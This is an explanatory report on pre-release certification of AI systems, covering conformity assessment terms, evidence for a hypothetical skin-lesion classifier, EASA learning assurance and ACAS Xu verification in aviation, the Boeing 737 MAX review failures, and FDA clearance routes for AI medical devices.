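# Certifying AI Systems Before Release: What Is Tested and Whether Sector-Specific Standards Work

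## What certifying an AI system means and what is checked before release

Certifying an AI system means checking the system, or the company behind it, against stated requirements before anyone may sell or use the system. Strictly, a certificate is an independent body's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets those requirements. In everyday use, "certification" also covers schemes where the maker checks its own product or a government office reviews the maker's paperwork. All of these schemes have a release gate, a point that a system may pass only after someone has produced the required evidence and someone has accepted it.

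Certification before release is much older than AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on the leading AI companies, traces compulsory aircraft certification in the United States to a 1926 law, and the approval of medicines before sale to 1937, when a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. AI systems are harder to certify because machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data. Nobody wrote down the rules they follow, so an assessor cannot find them by reading the code.

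### Standards, conformity assessment and certificates

The vocabulary of certification comes from the trade in ordinary goods. A standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods for doing or measuring something. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain that a performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure it must withstand and a test for it, while a design standard requires copper of a given thickness. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave makers free to find better designs.

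Performance standards need agreed numerical thresholds, which AI often lacks. Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's national accreditation body, write in *AI Certification* that there is no common threshold for acceptable bias in a dataset or for calling a model robust. They also want certification schemes written for particular sectors and technologies, which is one side of a long debate about how broadly a standard should apply. A horizontal standard applies to AI in every industry, a sector-specific standard to one industry such as aviation, and a use-specific standard to one task such as ranking job applicants.

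Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether stated requirements are met, including a maker's own check. The first step is to gather evidence. Testing measures a property by a set method, inspection examines a product or design (often with some professional judgement), and an audit systematically examines records and other information. Someone then reviews the evidence and issues a statement, which is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if it comes from the maker and a certification if it comes from an independent body. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying or testing body is competent and impartial.

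Evaluations, licences and audits are easily confused with certification. An evaluation is any measurement of the characteristics of a system or company, and it can produce a number without a verdict. A licence is permission from a public authority, which may require a certificate first, but having a certificate is not the same as having permission. "Audit" has the least settled meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it only for examinations of the technology, and uses "assurance" for work that also covers the development process. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 publications on AI audits and compared them with aerospace practice, where auditors are independent, follow a traceable procedure and test a whole system when the requirement concerns the whole system. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks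 one or more of these features.

A statement of conformity, such as a certificate, carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) repeats this general rule. It is an early draft of 42007, the guidance on AI certification schemes that the international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing. The guidance is unfinished, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took public comments on a newer draft until 3 November 2026.

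### Who does the checking

Assessors classify the parties who check a product by their interest in its sale. The maker is the first party, the customer is the second, and a body with no stake in the sale is the third. *Learn the Basics*, an archived NIST page, adds the government, which has a separate role where the law sets the requirements. According to the table in StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, a maker may test, inspect and declare conformity, but may not certify or accredit.

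The maker knows the product best but also has the strongest reason to pass it. Carnahan and Phelps consider a maker's declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards. A customer can try the product in its own setting, which may tell it more than any general test, but other buyers learn nothing unless the customer publishes the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that independent bodies may be free of conflicts of interest and still see too little of the system to judge its risks.

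A state can check products itself or supervise others who do. The US Federal Communications Commission lets private bodies it has approved certify radio transmitters, and requires them to keep testing samples after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar arrangement for the most capable AI, on the grounds that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Under its proposal, governments would still accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

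*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, sets out the range of assessment procedures in European product law. Under module A, the maker checks its own design and production. Under module G, a notified body (an organisation designated by an EU member state to assess products under EU law) verifies every item. Because copies of a program are identical, for most software it makes more sense to check each version than each copy.

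### A system, a model or an organisation

Product certification, which covers a complete system for a stated use, comes closest to what a buyer wants to know. It doesn't cover other uses, later versions or properties that the scheme left out. Carnahan and Phelps warn of a coffee pot certified for electrical safety under a standard that covers only the cord, not the heating element. The risk of a similar gap is high for AI because the ISO/IEC draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might examine, from accuracy to verifiability, and its drafters expected most schemes to pick only a few. They wanted the certificate to identify the exact system, its intended uses and users and, where relevant, the uses it is not meant for. They were unsure how to decide how large a patch may be before the system needs a fresh assessment.

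A certificate might instead cover a model, the trained component that turns an input into an output. One model can be used in many products, especially a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks. A good test result for the model doesn't show how it will behave in a product with a camera, a screen, a cut-off score and a hurried user. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls judging the whole by a part in this way "abstraction error". This error seems to be the norm in the field. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which about 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% the full system. Davis and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and they attribute the crashes largely to how the software, aircraft and pilot training fitted together.

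The third thing that can be certified is an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records by which it runs its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main standard of this kind for AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that such a certificate is evidence about how a company governs its systems, and that the conduct of a particular system must be examined separately. Buyers often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024).

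Kuch and Kirmes nonetheless call these certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex models whose behaviour nobody can predict well, because a well-run company at least controls where its system operates and monitors what goes in and comes out. This is a fair argument for requiring good management, but it rests on the lack of agreed direct tests and is not evidence that certified companies build safer systems. The ISO/IEC draft records an objection that a company sets its own objectives under such a standard and may set them lower than the people affected would accept.

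### Intended purpose and operating conditions

Suppose a company has built a skin-lesion classifier, a program that uses a photograph of a mark on the skin to advise a doctor whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Before anyone can test the program, the company has to state what it is for.

The intended purpose is the use, users and setting for which the maker says the system is meant. Here it might be helping family doctors decide which adults to refer. The operating conditions are the inputs, places and circumstances in which the maker claims the system works. Here they might be two named models of magnifying camera, a minimum image sharpness, all skin tones, and no lesions under nails. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of definitions from the EU AI Act, defines the intended purpose by what the maker says in advertisements and sales material as well as in the instructions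 and technical documents. A maker that advertised the classifier for home use would therefore widen its intended purpose, whatever it had written in the manual. The Act has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for unintended uses that are predictable, such as a doctor photographing a lesion with an ordinary phone.

### The four areas of evidence

Medical regulators have partly specified the evidence a system like this needs. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, published ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (January 2025). According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the principles include continuous monitoring and tests that simulate real-world conditions. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) extends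 the work to the whole life of a device. The evidence for the classifier covers data, training, testing and monitoring.

The assessor checks the data by asking which hospitals, cameras and years the photographs came from, and how they were labelled. A label from a pathologist who has examined tissue under a microscope is much more reliable than one from a doctor who has only looked at the picture. Doctors rarely cut out lesions that look harmless, so the "harmless" labels are likely to be the less reliable ones. To check coverage, the assessor counts cancers as well as photographs for each skin tone, age band and part of the body included in the system's intended purpose.

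The company must also keep its test photographs separate from the rest. The European Commission's page distinguishes training data, which the system learns from; validation data, which developers use to tune it; and testing data, which they keep for an independent evaluation before release. All photographs of the same patient have to go in the same set. If one photograph of a mole is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can score well by recognising that mole.

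**Training.** The evidence is mostly records of which data, code and settings produced each version of the model, and who approved it. The records should also include the cut-off score, because lowering it makes the classifier flag more cancers and more harmless lesions even if the model stays the same. Training is reproducible if someone who repeats it from these records gets a model that performs the same within a stated margin. Otherwise, a company that discovers a batch of wrong labels cannot easily work out how they affected the product. The Schwartz Reisman Institute counts reproducibility among the open problems for certifiers, since AI systems change gradually and nobody can be sure of recreating a past version.

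The main measure for the classifier is sensitivity, the share of cancers that it detects. A program can get a perfect sensitivity score by flagging every lesion, so the assessor also needs specificity, the share of harmless lesions that the program correctly clears. The company and the assessor should set the pass marks and the number of cancers the test must contain before anyone runs it.

Suppose the classifier detects 180 of 200 cancers. Its sensitivity in the test is 90%, but another 200 patients would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% interval shows the range of true sensitivities that fit the result. By the Wilson method, it contains every true value *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where one standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and *n* is the number of cancers. For 180 of 200, the interval runs from about 85% to 93%. If only 20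 of the cancers were in patients with dark skin and the classifier detected 18 of them, its sensitivity for these patients is also 90%, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The classifier may therefore miss anywhere from about 3% to 30% of cancers in patients with dark skin.

A pass mark of "at least 85%" is therefore incomplete, because it could apply to the observed share or to the whole interval. If it applies to the observed share, 17 of 20 is enough, and a classifier with a true sensitivity of only 80% would pass a 20-cancer test about two times in five. If the whole interval must lie above 85%, 180 of 200 just passes and 18 of 20 fails. Even a perfect 20 of 20 fails, because its interval starts at about 84%. Asking for 200 cancers in each of five patient groups means finding 1,000, which is expensive for a rare disease, and I suspect this cost explains many vague pass marks.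 The calculation also assumes that the test patients are a fair sample of the patients the classifier will be used on.

Assessors use stress tests to find failures that don't show up in average performance. They can blur the pictures, dim the light, switch cameras or submit a photograph of a tattoo. If doctors at one hospital tended to lay a ruler beside lesions that worried them, the classifier may have learned to detect rulers, and assessors can check for this by cropping the rulers out.

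These results don't apply far outside the operating conditions. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 lesions are cancers, it flags 180 cancers and 160 harmless lesions, so just over half of the lesions it flags are cancers. In a phone app for the general public, perhaps 10 of every 1,000 lesions are cancers. The same classifier would flag 9 of them and 198 harmless lesions, so only about one flagged lesion in 23 would be a cancer. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same with phone cameras and home lighting, which is doubtful.

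**Monitoring.** Before release, an assessor can examine only the arrangements for monitoring: whether the logs work, who reads them and what happens next. The logs should record the software version, the image quality, the advice and the doctor's decision. They will show false alarms fairly soon, because specialists examine the patients the classifier flags. Missed cancers are harder to find, because a patient who was sent home may go to another hospital a year later. The company therefore needs a way to follow up a sample of the people the classifier cleared. Monitoring also has to catch drift, which is a change in the system's inputs or surroundings, such as a new camera model, that can alter its performance.

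Incident reports need a named recipient and a deadline. The withdrawal plan needs a trigger that the company sets in advance, such as a set number of missed cancers in a quarter, and a person with the authority to act on it. EU law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching more customers, from recall, which returns, shuts down or disables the copies customers already have. For the classifier, the company would need to know which clinics run which version, and doctors would need a way to work without it the next morning.

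## Machine learning in aircraft: checking the data and the training process

To certify ordinary aircraft software, the maker shows which requirement each piece of code serves and how the tests covered it. The maker cannot trace a trained network in this way, because its behaviour depends on numbers set by an optimisation procedure. Aviation regulators are therefore turning to the data and the training process for evidence. So far they plan to accept such networks only where a failure would do limited harm.

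### Severity, rigour and tracing

Before anyone writes code, the maker's engineers work out what could happen if each function of the aircraft failed. The worst effect determines the software's assurance level, from A to E. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software (ED-12C in Europe), sets more objectives and requires harder tests for the higher levels.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly the tests must run the code |
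|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every decision goes each way |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

At levels A to C, the maker traces requirements from the aircraft down to the source code and must also be able to trace any line of code back to a requirement. The maker must remove or justify code that has no requirement. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, then check whether all the code ran during testing. Code that did not run suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

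The program that runs a neural network passes these checks too easily because it is mostly loops that multiply and add, which a reviewer can trace to a requirement to "compute the network". But the network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. Even a small collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 weights, and no engineer can trace any one of them to a specific requirement. Coverage is just as uninformative. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

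### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that the maker has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained part meets its requirements on inputs it has never seen. EASA set out the process in its March 2024 guidance. Makers still use ordinary engineering methods for the aircraft and its systems, and they apply the new steps to the part that contains the trained model. One of EASA's worked examples is a camera system that helps a pilot land.

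The first step is to define the operating conditions, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For a camera that finds the runway, the maker would list parameters such as distance, height, time of day, weather, image brightness and blur from vibration, and give each a range. One range may depend on another; for example, the permitted sideways offset might shrink as the aircraft gets closer. Specialists review the list for errors and gaps. The reviewed list, linked to the operating conditions of the whole system, is the evidence. The maker also has to provide a way to detect inputs outside the network's ranges, which may be narrower than the system's.

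Next the maker writes requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling and protection against corruption. These also specify how separate the training, validation and test sets must be. The reviewer can then check the data against the requirements. Without them, a maker could collect whatever pictures were easy to get and justify the choice afterwards.

The maker then checks that the collected data are complete and representative. Complete data cover every part of the operating conditions. One way to check this is to divide each parameter into bands and count the examples in every combination. Six parameters with ten bands each give a million combinations, so a set of 100,000 pictures leaves at least 90% of them empty. Representative data occur in the right proportions. For simple parameters, the maker can check this with standard statistical tests such as chi-square. A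 set gathered on ordinary flights may have realistic proportions but hardly any fog, while a set that fills every combination equally has far too much. Neither method covers much of what is in the pictures, and EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible background. It expects extensive expert judgement in each case.

This step produces counts, test results, an analysis of labelling and sensor errors, and a record tracing each data set to its source. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the training or validation sets. Frames from one landing video, like photographs of one patient, should also stay in the same set.

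For the training step, the maker records the type of model, the learning algorithm, the error measure that training will minimise, the starting values and the expected performance. It keeps the training curves and validation results, shows that the process is reproducible, and assesses any later shrinking of the model. The maker also confirms that the system cannot keep learning in service. EASA requires the maker to set and document the acceptable levels of error and robustness, so these levels are specific to each project and don't appear in the guidance.

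EASA's most ambitious demand in this step is a "generalisation bound", a guaranteed limit on the gap between the error the maker measured and the error to expect in operation. Formally, the gap must stay below some *ε* with a probability of more than 1 − *δ*. EASA gives a classical bound for a model trained on *n* examples:

gap < √((*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. It grows with the size of the network. With *d* = 10,000 (modest for a neural network), a million training examples and *δ* = 1%, the bound is about 0.23, so a model with a measured error rate of 2% could have a true rate of 25%. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

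It suggests using testing to bound the error rate instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 26,500 independent test cases are enough to show with 99% confidence that the true error rate is within one percentage point of the measured one. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of real operation. One percentage point is coarse by aviation's standards. Regulators expect "major" failures to occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a maker whose network can't meet such a figure alone has to add monitors and backups.

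The maker first checks the trained model on the test set. The results go back to the engineers who assessed the aircraft's safety, and every requirement needs a matching test. The maker adds noise to the inputs, tries snow and fog, feeds in pictures from outside the operating conditions and searches for inputs that fool the model. It also retrains the model on slightly different data to see whether the result changes much. EASA wants the performance tests to cover all pairs of operating parameters. In the example above, that means 1,500 combinations of bands, which is feasible. However, the tests could miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, a wet runway and patches of snow together. If the maker changes the model after a poor result, the test set may no longer count as independent, and the maker may need a new one.

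The work so far concerns a model on the developer's computers. To put it in an aircraft, engineers freeze it, convert it to another format and perhaps store its weights with fewer digits. Each change can alter the output slightly, so the last major step is to verify the model again on the target hardware. The evidence is a list of every conversion, a comparison of the original and converted models against tolerances set beforehand, a second run of the test set, and tests with the actual sensors connected. For conventional processors the maker can mostly follow existing guidance, but EASA says that graphics processors, the usual hardware for neural networks, need guidance that does not exist yet.

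A final review confirms that the earlier checks were complete. The maker archives the data sets and tools along with the model, so that an investigator can later reconstruct how the model was made. This process documents data and training much more fully than most AI developers could. But it has hardly any record in service, and nobody yet knows whether networks that pass it fail less often than networks that pass ordinary tests.

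### What formal verification proved about ACAS Xu

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a range, whereas testing checks only a sample. EASA considers it promising but, for now, limited to small regions around chosen inputs. The best-known trial of formal verification used ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first computed the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that researchers then trained neural networks, which take up about three megabytes, to imitate the table.

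There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes their structure. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged.

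This simplicity makes proof possible. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear formula, and checking whether it can break a linear rule is routine. But there can be up to 2^300 patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids trying most of them. The user gives it a range for each input and the opposite of the desired property. The solver either finds an input in those ranges that breaks the property or proves that none exists.

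One of the ten properties is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The researchers proved this for all 42 networks they checked. The proof covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and on a heading within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite the drone's, with speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder.

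The proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges, which testing could not do. But the ranges make up only about one forty-millionth of a network's input space. At those speeds the aircraft would also meet in less than a second, so the property rules out a gross error without showing that a warning comes in time. For a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score, but the solver found a counterexample in 35 of the 36 networks checked. Another property, that a network would never advise a strong turn when the aircraft were far apart in height, covered the full input range of the single network it was checked on, but the solver ran out of time.

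*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that verifying one of these networks takes many hours, and that the solver may still have no answer after twelve. The networks are also tiny by current standards, with five numbers as input, whereas a camera supplies millions of pixels. The method can check only properties that engineers think of and can write as linear conditions. It assumes the sensor readings are correct and checks one piece of advice at a time, so it does not show that a drone following the advice for a minute would stay clear of other aircraft. A proof about the mathematical network also may not hold for the version on an aircraft's computer, which uses rounded arithmetic.

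ACAS Xu was also an unusually favourable case because its table gives the intended answer for any situation. The developers could therefore produce as much correctly labelled data as they liked, whereas no such table exists for photographs of runways. EASA makes an exception for imitations like the ACAS Xu network and allows a test set that comes entirely from a high-fidelity model.

### The rules as of December 2026, and what they exclude

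EASA can apply its March 2024 guidance to individual projects through special conditions, although the guidance is not binding law. At first, EASA will accept only systems in which the learned part is at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, the limit is level D. EASA will not accept learning in flight at any level.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first AI rules, a set of general specifications that respond to the EU AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general framework to each branch of aviation. In a draft dated 3 June, EASA (2026) extended its guidance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human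 present.

The more detailed industry standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are preparing it jointly under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only supervised learning in which training ends before release, and only up to level C. It will not cover information security or human factors. For some air traffic control software, it would go one level higher than EASA will accept at first. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

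The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken the original safety case. The first approvals will go to fixed models. A maker may still retrain a model on the ground and install the new version, but the need to assure each update limits how often this can happen, according to the roadmap as cited by Unmanned Airspace.

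The FAA's first worked example is a small Collins network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the rules. The function is a sensible place to start because it is at level D and the pilot can ignore it, but the example gives little indication of whether the same evidence would be enough for a function that could bring an aircraft down.

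The FAA also wants the draft standard to put less emphasis on how the maker developed the model and more on measured properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This objection is serious because a maker can follow every step of a process and still end up with a poor model, and good records would not make it safer. But test results hold only as far as the test data resemble real flights, and to judge that, a reviewer has to examine how the maker collected the data. In practice, a regulator therefore needs both kinds of evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

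### The Boeing 737 MAX: delegated review and a late change

How well strict rules work also depends on who applies them. Engineers wrote the flight-control software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes by hand, not with machine learning. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous, so tracing every line of code back to them would not have exposed the fault.

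The software, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Boeing first designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. That version activated only when the angle and g-force readings were both high, and it could move the horizontal tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A single faulty angle sensor could then trigger it repeatedly, as happened on both flights.

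Boeing did not fully reassess the safety of the changed design. Its earlier analysis had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a failed angle sensor, a failure that also sets off several other alarms and distracts the crew.

The FAA was badly placed to notice because it had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees, who approved documents on its behalf. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers said they did not. The same year, a House of Representatives committee published results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Regulators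 usually delegate because the maker knows the product and they are short of specialists. Both reasons applied here, but delegation works only if the regulator hears about the changes that matter. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the people who act for it and required makers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

Learning assurance has the same weak point. EASA's level C limit keeps learned systems out of the most safety-critical functions only if the maker correctly judges the worst effect of a failure and reassesses it whenever the function changes. Retraining makes this harder because it can change every weight in a network without changing the network's stated purpose.

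## Medical devices: clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed AI in medical devices since 1995, while aviation regulators are still writing the rules for their first learned systems. By September 2026, the FDA's list of medical devices that use AI had 1,614 entries. Nearly all of them reached the market after their makers showed that the device was similar enough to something already on sale. A few had to pass a trial on patients first.

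The FDA can review software only if the law counts it as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the law excludes administrative programs, general wellness apps and patient-record systems. It also excludes some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. A hospital may therefore use a good deal of AI that no regulator has examined.

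### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market by a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker names a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended purpose. If the new device works differently, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

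The FDA's 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing, in which researchers enrol patients under a plan written beforehand instead of reusing old records (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). Suppose a company has written a program that marks possible nodules on chest scans, and a competitor already sells one. The company can test its program on a few hundred stored scans that radiologists have labelled. If it performs about as well as the competitor's program, called the predicate, the FDA can clear it before any doctor has used it on a patient.

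The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, which may have been cleared the same way. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, cite a finding that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence can pass down such a chain. The argument for 510(k) is that a full trial of the fortieth device for marking nodules would be expensive and teach us little, which is reasonable if somebody tested the first one well.

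A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, so its maker uses the De Novo route and must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Once authorised, the device can serve as a predicate for others. High-risk (class III) devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence, often from trials.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | AI devices listed, September 2026 |
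|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a predicate | Substantial equivalence to the predicate | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, without a predicate | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

These counts come from the FDA's list, as tallied in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices. The total is approximate because the FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms (Carey, *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*). A device may be missing if its summary doesn't mention AI.

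### A demanding gate: the trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and people may lose sight before they notice anything wrong. Treatment works best early, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination. The company IDx built a system, IDx-DR, for use in ordinary clinics. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the program recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in a year. No doctor has to look at the pictures. In 2018 no predicate existed for a program that made this decision alone, so IDx took the De Novo route.

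Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded IDx, and colleagues published the trial's results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary-care sites in the United States. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received a few hours' training, as they would in normal use. IDx froze the program before the trial, and an outside research organisation controlled access to the data so the company could not adjust the program to fit the results.

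Each participant also had a better examination for comparison, in which professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the layers of the retina. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin then graded the disease on an established scale. The trial counted a participant as having the disease if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina.

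The preset thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Of the 819 participants with usable results from both examinations, 198 had the disease. IDx-DR detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. (The published paper gives 87.2% and 90.7%, after an adjustment for the extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar whom the researchers recruited to find enough cases.)

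The 95% interval for sensitivity, by the Wilson method, runs from about 82% to 91%, so it extends below the threshold even though the observed sensitivity was above it. The whole interval for specificity lies above its threshold. IDx-DR referred 238 people, of whom 173 had the disease, and gave a negative result to 581, of whom 25 had it. It gave no result for another 33, about 4% of the people the reading centre could grade, and a clinic would also have to send such patients to a specialist.

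The trial tested the complete product, including the camera and inexperienced users, in the setting where clinics would use it. It did not test whether the product reduced blindness, which also depends on whether patients attend their specialist appointments. The FDA accordingly limited its authorisation to adults aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera.

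A De Novo decision also sets "special controls", which later devices of the same type must meet. For software that diagnoses disease from retinal images, these include clinical performance data from the expected conditions of use. Eyenuk, whose competing system EyeArt was cleared through 510(k) in 2020, therefore submitted data from its own prospective trial. The evidence needed for a 510(k) depends heavily on the controls for that type of device, and most AI devices do not need a prospective trial.

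### How much evidence the public can see

Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Nearly half (46.7%) did not report the design of the study behind the decision, and 95.5% gave no demographic details of the patients. Only 24% reported the device's sensitivity. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300, which is too few to estimate performance reliably in smaller groups of patients.

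Carey notes that the FDA's public documents omit most of what companies submit. A maker may therefore have given the agency details that are missing from the public summary. But a hospital choosing between two products has only the public documents, and often cannot tell whether either product was tested on patients like the hospital's.

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials of 1,357 devices authorised up to 5 December 2025 and found them for 34. Three of these trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Radiology had three registered trials for 1,059 devices.

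These are minimum figures, since the researchers found trials mostly through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed others. Lin and colleagues, who searched more broadly, matched 39% of the devices they studied to at least one peer-reviewed publication. Some devices may also not need a trial that measures patient outcomes. If doctors already know that early treatment saves sight, a good test of whether a program finds the disease provides most of the evidence needed. This argument is weaker for a program that finds more small abnormalities of uncertain importance, because some patients will then have unnecessary biopsies.

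### Changing a device after clearance

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If a maker wants to retrain its model, it may need another review, which discourages both improvements and repairs. To avoid this, the maker can describe future changes in its original application, in what the FDA calls a "predetermined change control plan". If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), applies to all three routes and is not binding.

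A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, which must be specific and stay within the intended purpose. It also states how often updates will happen, whether they are automatic, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. The second is a protocol for making and checking each change. *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, divides this protocol into data management, retraining, performance tests with preset pass marks, and procedures for releasing the update and informing users. The third is the maker's assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

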